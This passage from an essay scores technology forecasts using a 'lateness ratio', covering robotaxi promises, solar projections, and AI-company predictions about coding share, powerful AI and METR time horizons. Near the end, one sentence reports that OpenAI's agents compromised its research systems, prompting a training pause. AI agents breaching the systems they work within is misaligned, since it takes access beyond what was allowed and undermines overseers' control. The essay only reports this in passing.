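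| Elon Musk | July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for half of Americans | End of 2025 | Missed |

These failures are a skewed sample because they are some of the most famous, but a broader list looks no better. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviewed 20 forecasts by major executives that he had collected in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he judged that none had come true. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as driverless if staff can guide it remotely.

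People with less at stake made the same mistake. The news site Business Insider said in 2016 that there would be 10 million autonomous vehicles on the road by 2020. Urmson, who later co-founded the self-driving company Aurora, told the site Self Driving Cars 360 that "none of us really understood just how hard this problem was". At least part of the error therefore came from not knowing how hard the problem was. But reporters may have repeated what the companies told them, in which case their forecasts are not independent evidence.

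### Driverless services in late 2026

Passengers in many American cities can now hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat. The largest service is Waymo, which grew out of Google's project. It operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Figures from California's utilities regulator support the company's account. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

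In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff still assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. Brooks had written in January that remote help was believed to happen every few miles. The rate in the regulator's data is far lower, although the data may omit help given to cars that kept moving. Waymo isn't yet profitable. The division of Google's parent company that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million.

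Tesla is well behind Waymo. By November it was offering rides without a safety monitor in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026). *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives Tesla's best week as 558,000 driverless miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) puts Tesla's fleet at a little over 1,300 vehicles, about 0.13% of the million that Musk had promised for 2020. But Tesla's total unsupervised mileage grew quickly, from 380,000 in late July to over a million by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

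### Measuring how late a forecast was

Five years' delay is a serious error in a one-year forecast but a modest one in a forecast for thirty years ahead. A simple way to allow for this is to divide the actual wait by the promised wait:

lateness ratio = (date it happened − date of forecast) ÷ (date promised − date of forecast)

A ratio of 1 means the technology arrived on time, 2 means people waited twice as long as promised, and anything below 1 means it came early. The ratio can depend heavily on what counts as keeping the promise. For example, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, but did not open one to everyone in San Francisco, a much harder city to drive in, until June 2024.

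| Forecast | Event counted as keeping it | Promised wait | Actual wait | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | Public rides near Phoenix | 5 years | 8.0 years | 1.6 |
| Brin, 2012 | Public rides in San Francisco | 5 years | 11.8 years | 2.4 |
| Urmson, 2015 | Public rides near Phoenix | 4.5 years | 5.6 years | 1.2 |
| Urmson, 2015 | Public rides in San Francisco | 4.5 years | 9.3 years | 2.1 |
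| Musk, 2019 | Any Tesla rides without a monitor | 1.7 years | About 7 years | About 4 |

The last row makes Musk's forecast look more accurate than it was, because it leaves out the million cars. According to Brooks, Tesla's paying passengers still rode with a human monitor at the end of 2025. By June 2026, Tesla was expanding its unsupervised service in Austin (iTech Post, *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow*, 2026).

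Calculating ratios only for events that have happened leaves out the worst forecasts. For events that haven't happened, one can calculate the minimum ratio so far. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis had a ratio of at least 4.5 by December 2026, and the ratio rises every month that they fail to appear. In July 2025 he predicted that Tesla's service would be available to half of Americans in 161 days. About 500 days later it was still confined to Texas and Florida, which together hold about a sixth of the population, so the ratio for that forecast is already above 3.

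If a forecaster repeats a promise every year, each repetition also needs a score. Suppose someone says "next year" every year from 2019 to 2025, and the event happens in 2026. The ratios of actual to predicted wait are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The final forecast is exactly right, and the forecaster is likely to mention that one afterwards, but the average ratio is 4.

A forecaster can reasonably keep moving a date back, as the one who gave human-level AI a 3.4% chance each year did, but this is much harder to defend when the forecaster is confident. If Musk had given each promise only an even chance, and those odds were right, he would have missed five in a row about 3% of the time. He usually sounded much surer. On 3 December 2026 he told Tesla's shareholders he was 99% confident that its unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", according to Ehsan (2026), in *Elon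 Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*.

Like the heads of AI companies, Musk has an enormous stake in what investors believe. Ehsan writes that autonomy supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value, and Musk's pay package includes a target of a million robotaxis. Reuters reports that he calls himself pathologically optimistic, which would make his forecasts sincere. But Ehsan notes that the 99% forecast was personal and separate from Tesla's guidance, whereas Michael Saylor's bitcoin forecast went into Strategy's profit guidance. This separation is slight evidence that Musk overstates strategically, though a cautious company might exclude even a sincere forecast of this kind from its guidance. Musk's stated plans have shrunk quickly. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he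 was talking about doubling a fleet of roughly 30.

### Sceptics who were too late

On 1 January 2018, Brooks forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years earlier than he had predicted. If that service counts, it took 6.5 years to arrive when he had forecast at least 14, a lateness ratio of 0.46. By the same San Francisco test, the ratio for Urmson, an insider, was 2.1, so he was too optimistic by about the same factor of two that Brooks was too pessimistic.

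Brooks doesn't fully concede the point, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo doesn't always stop exactly where a passenger wants. His objection has some merit, since he had defined driverless to mean no human help. But he has since also been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its taxis with no steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment", and Tesla began running them in Austin that September.

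Sceptics can also mistake a setback for permanent failure. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered some driverless taxis off the streets. Less than six months later, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco.

### Forecasts of solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, had no particular wish for solar power to succeed. In 2000 it forecast that the world would have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2020, according to an article on Energy Bulletin. By 2020 the world had a little over 700 GW, about 40 times the forecast.

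The world reached 18 GW in about 2009, after nine years instead of 20, for a lateness ratio of 0.45, almost the same as Brooks's. When a technology grows exponentially, a forecast that is off by a factor of about two in time can be off by a factor of 40 in quantity.

The agency repeated the error for many years. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how it assumed that the world would keep installing panels at about the current rate. Each year it raised the starting point to match the latest figures but hardly changed the trend. In early 2016 it projected additions of 50 GW a year, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). Two years later its main scenario had annual additions declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In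 2024 the world added more than 400 GW. These repeated errors ran in the opposite direction from Musk's, and the agency had no obvious hope or investment to explain them.

The environmental campaign group Greenpeace strongly wanted solar power to succeed. It published scenarios called *Energy [R]evolution*, some of them jointly with wind and solar trade associations, whose members stood to profit. RenewEconomy's *Renewable energy boom underestimated by nearly all* describes a comparison by the firm Meister Consultants Group, in which only the most aggressive projections, such as Greenpeace's, came close to the actual growth of wind and solar power. Greenpeace's 2010 scenario was almost exactly right about wind. CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* (2015) points out that the scenario was also the most accurate about solar, even though actual solar capacity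 was nearly double its projection.

Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* gives the growth rates behind these forecasts. Compounding them over ten years shows how far apart they were:

| Source of growth rate | Growth per year | Capacity after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, lowest | 16% | 4.4 times as large |
| Greenpeace, lowest | 24% | 8.6 times as large |
| IEA and Greenpeace, highest | 32% | 16 times as large |
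| Actual average, 1998–2010 | 38% | 25 times as large |

The comparison is rough because the IEA's rates come from forecasts for 1998 to 2010 and Greenpeace's come from scenarios published between 2007 and 2010. Greenpeace also had the advantage of seeing several more years of rapid growth.

For 2025, however, Greenpeace's most ambitious scenario of 2015 was more accurate than the IEA's main scenario of 2022. Greenpeace's scenario had 2,000 GW of solar capacity by that year. The IEA's implied only about 1,500 GW, interpolating linearly between the years it gave, although the world already had nearly 1,200 GW. The actual total was well over 2,000 GW. But advocates could also overestimate. In 2017 researchers at LUT University in Finland published a scenario for running the world's power system entirely on renewable energy, which had about 3,500 GW of solar capacity in 2025.

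### Why the energy agency was too low

One explanation is that the IEA based its main scenarios on policies that governments had already adopted or announced. It did not try to predict new policies, although its readers wanted a forecast. When a country introduced a new subsidy, installations overtook the scenario, and CleanTechnica attributes the smaller error in the agency's 2010 figures partly to new policies. But the assumption of fixed policies can't easily explain why the IEA kept expecting growth to stop after policies had changed year after year.

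The agency also seems to have underestimated how fast costs would fall. In 2015 the Energy Watch Group, which favours renewable energy, complained that the industry had already reached the solar costs that the IEA expected for 2025 to 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015).

The two errors reinforce each other. As a rule of thumb, the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. If capacity grows by 19% a year, it doubles about 2.5 times in a decade, and the price falls by 43%. If it grows by 38% a year, it doubles about 4.6 times, and the price falls by 65%. Cheaper panels attract more buyers. A forecaster who assumes too little growth will therefore predict prices that are too high, and those prices will seem to justify the low growth forecast.

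Greenpeace's success doesn't prove that its hopes improved its judgment. Its scenarios described how the world could reach a goal, so they would have shown rapid growth whether or not the evidence supported it. Bloomberg New Energy Finance, a research firm, also forecast continued growth in 2015 (pv magazine, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*), so a forecaster could see the trend without being a campaigner. Hope may still have helped by making Greenpeace willing to publish a figure that looked extreme.

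The IEA eventually made large upward revisions to its renewables forecasts in the early 2020s, which Carbon Brief describes in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. More recently, in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, the agency expected renewable capacity to more than double by 2030.

### A cost trend and a tail of rare situations

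Solar forecasters had long records of panel prices and installed capacity. Factories made the same simple product repeatedly, and each improvement was useful immediately, because a slightly cheaper or better panel will sell even if it is far from perfect. The trend was not certain to continue, but anyone could check it against new figures each year.

A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is still dangerous, and engineers can't list the remaining 1% in advance. According to the BBC, Urmson said in 2015 that Google's cars had encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck, and a child in a toy car on the road. The cars slowed down and responded appropriately both times, but this gave him little idea of what other situations they had yet to encounter.

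By then Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, and that a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. A car will then meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. After 700,000 miles, the chance that the fleet has never met a particular kind is e^(−0.7), or about 50%, so the engineers would still not know about roughly 500 kinds. They might estimate how many were left, but not how hard each would be to solve.

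Waymo's cars were still encountering such situations after driving hundreds of times as far. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked intersections. In 2026 several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway. The company had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the corrections had not solved the problem and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November.

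Forecasters could now extrapolate from figures on self-driving cars, as solar forecasters did with costs. Brooks thinks the most important figure is how often people have to intervene, because that will determine whether the services make a profit. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's rate of remote help in California was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The rate has not yet fallen as the price of solar panels did, though two quarters are too few to establish a trend. Collisions did fall, to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data.

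Forecasts based on measured trends can also fail. The stock-to-flow model fitted bitcoin's past prices closely but predicted later ones badly. There was more reason to expect the solar trend to continue, because making more panels gave manufacturers practice and larger factories, which lowered costs. The solar trend also measured something close to what people wanted to forecast, whereas the falling cost of reading DNA was little help in predicting how soon Kurzweil's readers would live longer.

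Self-driving cars and solar power were selected as examples, and both are well known because the forecasts were so wrong. They show that advocates can predict a technology's arrival much too early and detached experts much too late, but not how often either happens. Estimating that would require choosing a large set of technologies, including forgotten ones, without knowing how they turned out, and scoring advocates and detached experts on the same questions.

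## Dated predictions by AI company leaders and staff

The leaders of AI companies have much the same reasons to promise early dates as Elon Musk has with self-driving cars. They own shares, raise money from investors who want to hear about rapid progress, and compete for researchers who want to be part of it. The stakes grew in October 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

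These leaders also know things outsiders don't, because they use new models before anyone else can. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw some of this private evidence while studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An early date from Anthropic may therefore rest on evidence outsiders can't check. But it may still reflect wishful thinking. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what to make of it.

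### The forecast that AI would write 90% of the code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months.

Other company heads disagreed at once. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, thought AI could write 20% to 30% of code. Google's chief executive had already said that AI wrote more than 25% of his company's new code, so Krishna expected hardly any further growth.

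By September 2025, when the six months were up, Amodei was saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he recalled his forecast to Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and said that within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the first statement.

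Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, checked the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, so his figures are estimates. He thought that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning that the company accepted them into its shared codebase. The verdict on the forecast depends on which code one counts:

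| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged by the most automated teams at Anthropic | About 90% | Met |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Close |
| All lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Missed |
| All professional software | Presumably lower still | Missed by more |

Amodei had not said which of these he meant, so he could say the forecast came true while his critics disagreed. One critic, Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, marked the forecast "false in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025) and rejected the number of lines as a relevant measure.

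The October statement concerned code that Anthropic had already written, so uncertainty about the future can't excuse it. Greenblatt guessed that Amodei had only a vague idea of the share and described it in a way that made his forecast look good. That would resemble Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions, where loose wording made it possible to justify a motivated conclusion. The statement could also have been strategic overstatement. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic gains if people believe that AI is progressing fast and that the company's forecasts come true. But Anthropic also needs people to trust its warnings about dangerous models, which gives it a reason to be accurate.

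### How late the 90% came

AI's share of code kept rising after the deadline. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, January 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. The Decoder's article about that publication gave the figure as "over 90" in its headline and "more than 80 percent" in its text.

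By the autumn, the higher figure had appeared in Anthropic's application to sell shares, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that an amended version put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase above 90% in September 2026. A company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors in such a document, so this figure deserves more trust than a figure given on stage.

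If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged code, Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. Amodei had allowed six months at most, so the lateness ratio is between 2.3 and 3.0. Greenblatt had expected a wait of 9 to 15 months, so he may have been slightly too optimistic as well. The forecast that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026 was also too early for Anthropic as a whole, but Amodei had hedged it with "may".

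Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits Amodei's forecast on its anniversary. The blogger had put the date in his calendar, expecting to laugh at the forecast, but by then he thought AI probably did write 90% of all new lines of code. He objected that Amodei had made it sound as if AI would write the code that programmers used to write, when much of it was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

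The share of code written by Claude reveals little about how much work people do. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% was 1.6 times an engineer's output in 2024. For the third quarter, 金融界 gives an increase of more than 45 times. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the remaining tenth was more than 4.5 times the output of 2024. People were presumably not typing four times as fast, so either the figures count different things or the remaining tenth includes a lot of text that no person typed. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

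### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is about what it calls powerful AI, which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Amodei added that a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and called the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

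Anthropic worded the forecast differently in different places. Greenblatt collected the versions in a second post for Redwood Research in November 2025, with his reading of how likely each one made powerful AI sound:

| Where the forecast appeared | Wording | Probability it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026" | A substantial chance |
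| Anthropic's submission to the White House science office, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | A substantial chance |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Perhaps 80% by January 2029 |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | More than 50% |

The boldest wording appeared in the blog post, which presented itself as repeating the essay. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

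He then proposed a test that both sides could accept in advance. Powerful AI should be able to do, without human help, all or virtually all of the work of AI research and of the remote work of most companies and laboratories in most scientific fields. It should also be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast fails if AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

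Anthropic never said what probability it gave to powerful AI arriving. If it meant 50%, a miss would count only modestly against it, because it gave the same chance to powerful AI not arriving. Greenblatt gave that outcome 94%, so if powerful AI doesn't arrive, he will have done better by a factor of 0.94 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9. If it does arrive, Anthropic will have done better by a factor of 0.50 ÷ 0.06, or about 8. Anthropic would lose more credibility from a miss if it meant 80%.

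Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the progress that should come first, so that the forecast could be checked before 2027. In this timeline, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, when it would usually complete tasks that take an engineer many months. It would do virtually all research engineering by December 2026 and all AI research by February 2027. Anthropic could reject this timeline because Greenblatt derived it himself, but the company had published no such milestones beyond the forecasts about code.

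By that standard, the forecast was behind schedule in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate from September. "Leads" is another loose term, but 26% is far below the "virtually all" that the timeline requires within five months.

Evidence also suggests that progress has accelerated more than Greenblatt expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, and now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027.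 Greenblatt had thought that a speed-up of 1.7 times might require engineers to work ten times as fast, which he did not expect in 2026.

Anthropic has become vaguer about the date. *When AI builds itself*, the company's main public account of its progress in 2026, says that in 2027 AI may be able to do tasks that take a person weeks. Its timeline gives the date when AI will build and train its own successors as "20XX?". That stage, which is close to the first part of Greenblatt's test, is described as not inevitable, but the company says it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". This wording is more cautious than "we expect", and it can't turn out to be late because it gives no date.

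### How METR measures time horizons

Greenblatt argued against the forecast mainly from a trend in METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to express AI ability in human terms. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

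In a simple form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Greenblatt extrapolated the trend to the end of 2026 and got a horizon of 16 hours, or 3 hours if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. These two figures imply that *b* is about 0.83. Such a model would succeed on 91% of one-hour tasks and on 32% of tasks that take a working week of 40 hours. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do two days of work reliably, or that it fails at everything longer.

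Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's horizon can therefore jump from 3 to 30 minutes with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. The best models had already passed half an hour by early 2025, so the flat stretch does not explain their later growth.

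### The forecast of 16 hours

In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt had expected them to double about every 170 days (5.6 months). At that rate, models would have reached 27 hours in about May 2027, so they were roughly five and a half months ahead of his trend.

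The tasks had changed, however. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which left METR few ways to test a model that could work for longer. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an update early in 2026 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which made the trend look steeper. The November report added longer and harder tasks again. Some of the difference between 16 and 27 hours could come from the new tasks.

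METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical, all the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a range that includes Greenblatt's 16. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the evidence that progress beat Greenblatt's trend is stronger than the evidence for the 27-hour figure.

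An earlier result allows a fairer comparison. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that METR had put the horizon of one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Greenblatt had predicted that this would take about 14 months. It took seven at most, so the lateness ratio is 0.5 or less. Greenblatt's trend forecast was too slow by about the same factor as Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis, though his 6% probability for powerful AI may still prove sound.

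METR's 27-hour figure covers only tasks with answers that a computer can check, which also leaves out much of what powerful AI would have to do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research takes this kind of judgment, so powerful AI could take longer to arrive even if the time horizon grows quickly.

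### OpenAI's automated research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dates as internal goals that the company used for planning, and said that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". A company that plans around a date has some reason to believe it, so strategic overstatement is less likely. But a company may also aim for something it has only a modest chance of achieving, so these goals are not quite forecasts.

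OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that its agents, AI systems that act on their own for a while, did 3.1 working days of activity for every day that a person in its research organisation worked. Until June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and researchers were running more experiments than ever, although they also had more computing power.

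These figures mostly measure how much researchers used the agents. The agents' success rates are more relevant to the goal, and they generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did.

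Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result. The definition is still reasonable, because human interns also work on tasks that others define and need help along the way. OpenAI probably met its goal on time by that definition, but the evidence suggests it did not if an intern has to finish a few days' work alone.

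OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. An agent that needs help with most tasks of this length will seldom finish a three-day task on its own. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

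The November results also bear on Anthropic's forecast. Greenblatt suggested that if powerful AI was coming in March 2027, AI should usually manage tasks like writing efficient inference code for an unfamiliar chip by June 2026. Four months after that date, OpenAI's agents were failing at most inference coding. Anthropic's agents may be better, but OpenAI's were far from what Greenblatt described.

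Time horizons on METR's tasks may also overstate what AI can do inside a company. Greenblatt had guessed that a model's horizon on a company's own engineering tasks was about half its horizon on METR's. At OpenAI, agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, a ninth of the 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different models and kinds of work, and OpenAI counted only successes without human help. But Greenblatt expected AI to succeed on most day-long tasks inside companies by early 2027, and given OpenAI's results, he may have been too optimistic about those tasks while being too pessimistic about METR's tests.

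In the same September announcement, OpenAI's Pachocki also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. These calls are harder to explain if OpenAI only wanted to excite investors. Warnings that a product is dangerously powerful can be good publicity, but binding rules would restrict the company. That summer, OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents compromised its research systems.

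### Predictions beyond the three cases

These three forecasts are famous partly because people disputed them. Taylor's list is broader, though she calls it a convenience sample. She graded 12 predictions about 2025, including one of her own. She rated ten false, mostly false or likely false, and nine of these overestimated AI. The tenth, her own, underestimated how well language models would follow an intricate word puzzle. The only prediction she marked simply correct came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, who said no single system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

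Taylor warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress. Because of this publication bias, the nine errors are weak evidence of what the typical researcher expected. Few of the 12 predictions came from company leaders. The two that clearly did were Amodei's forecast about code and a 2024 forecast by Musk, who also runs an AI company, that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025.

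Some predictions by company staff on her list for later years have since come true. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. On METR's measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours by about March. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, but the agents designed every experiment. If that counts as a small discovery,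 OpenAI's forecast has come true.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published in June 2024. He also founded an investment firm that stood to profit if he was right. Reviewers in 2026 found that AI's capabilities, the growth in computing power and the amount of investment were all roughly in line with his predictions. They thought he had been wrong to expect freely available models to fall far behind, since Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the best. He had also predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and in March one reviewer put the highest figure at $60 billion. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade even these fairly specific claims, and an AI model wrote most of one of the reviews.

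The lateness ratio puts the main forecasts on one scale. Greenblatt's is included as a comparison from outside the companies:

| Forecast | Promised by | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not yet | At least 1.5 so far |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | At Anthropic, between May and September 2026 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
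| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Not yet due | Unknown |
| Schrittwieser, 2025: models work for eight hours | Mid-2026 | By about March 2026, on METR's tasks | Below 1 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: research intern | September 2026 | Met, on its own definition | About 1 |
| OpenAI, November 2025: very small discoveries | End of 2026 | April 2026, on a generous reading | Below 1 |
| Greenblatt, November 2025: 16-hour time horizon | End of 2026 | June 2026 or earlier | 0.5 or less |

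The two clear misses were sweeping statements by chief executives. The forecasts that came true on time or early were about narrower abilities, and some of them extended measured trends. Forecasts about solar power and self-driving cars showed a similar difference between measured trends and promises. With so few forecasts, the pattern could be due to chance, and some forecasts counted as successes partly because of generous definitions. Still, they show that people who work for AI companies don't always predict progress too early, and that a fixed discount would have made several of these forecasts less accurate.

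Vague wording protected the forecasters more than missed dates embarrassed them. Amodei could say that AI was writing 90% of the code about a year before this was true across Anthropic, and nobody could prove him wrong without the company's records. The same problem may return in March 2028, when OpenAI's second goal, an automated AI researcher, is due. OpenAI describes it as a system that can advance AI research "under human supervision". OpenAI's AI intern already works under human direction, and the company has not yet given a test that would distinguish the two.

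## How much faster AI users think they work

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from asking the people who use it. AI companies survey their staff about uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work. An uplift of 2 means working twice as fast. Forecasters extrapolate from the answers. To predict when AI could replace programmers, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, gives more weight to programmers' uplift than to time horizons or AI companies' revenue.

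When people report how much faster they worked with AI, they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it, because nobody does the same piece of work twice, once each way. These reports ought to be easier to get right than forecasts, since they concern work just done. But hope or expectation can still distort the guess, and no later event will show that it was wrong.

### A trial of early-2025 tools

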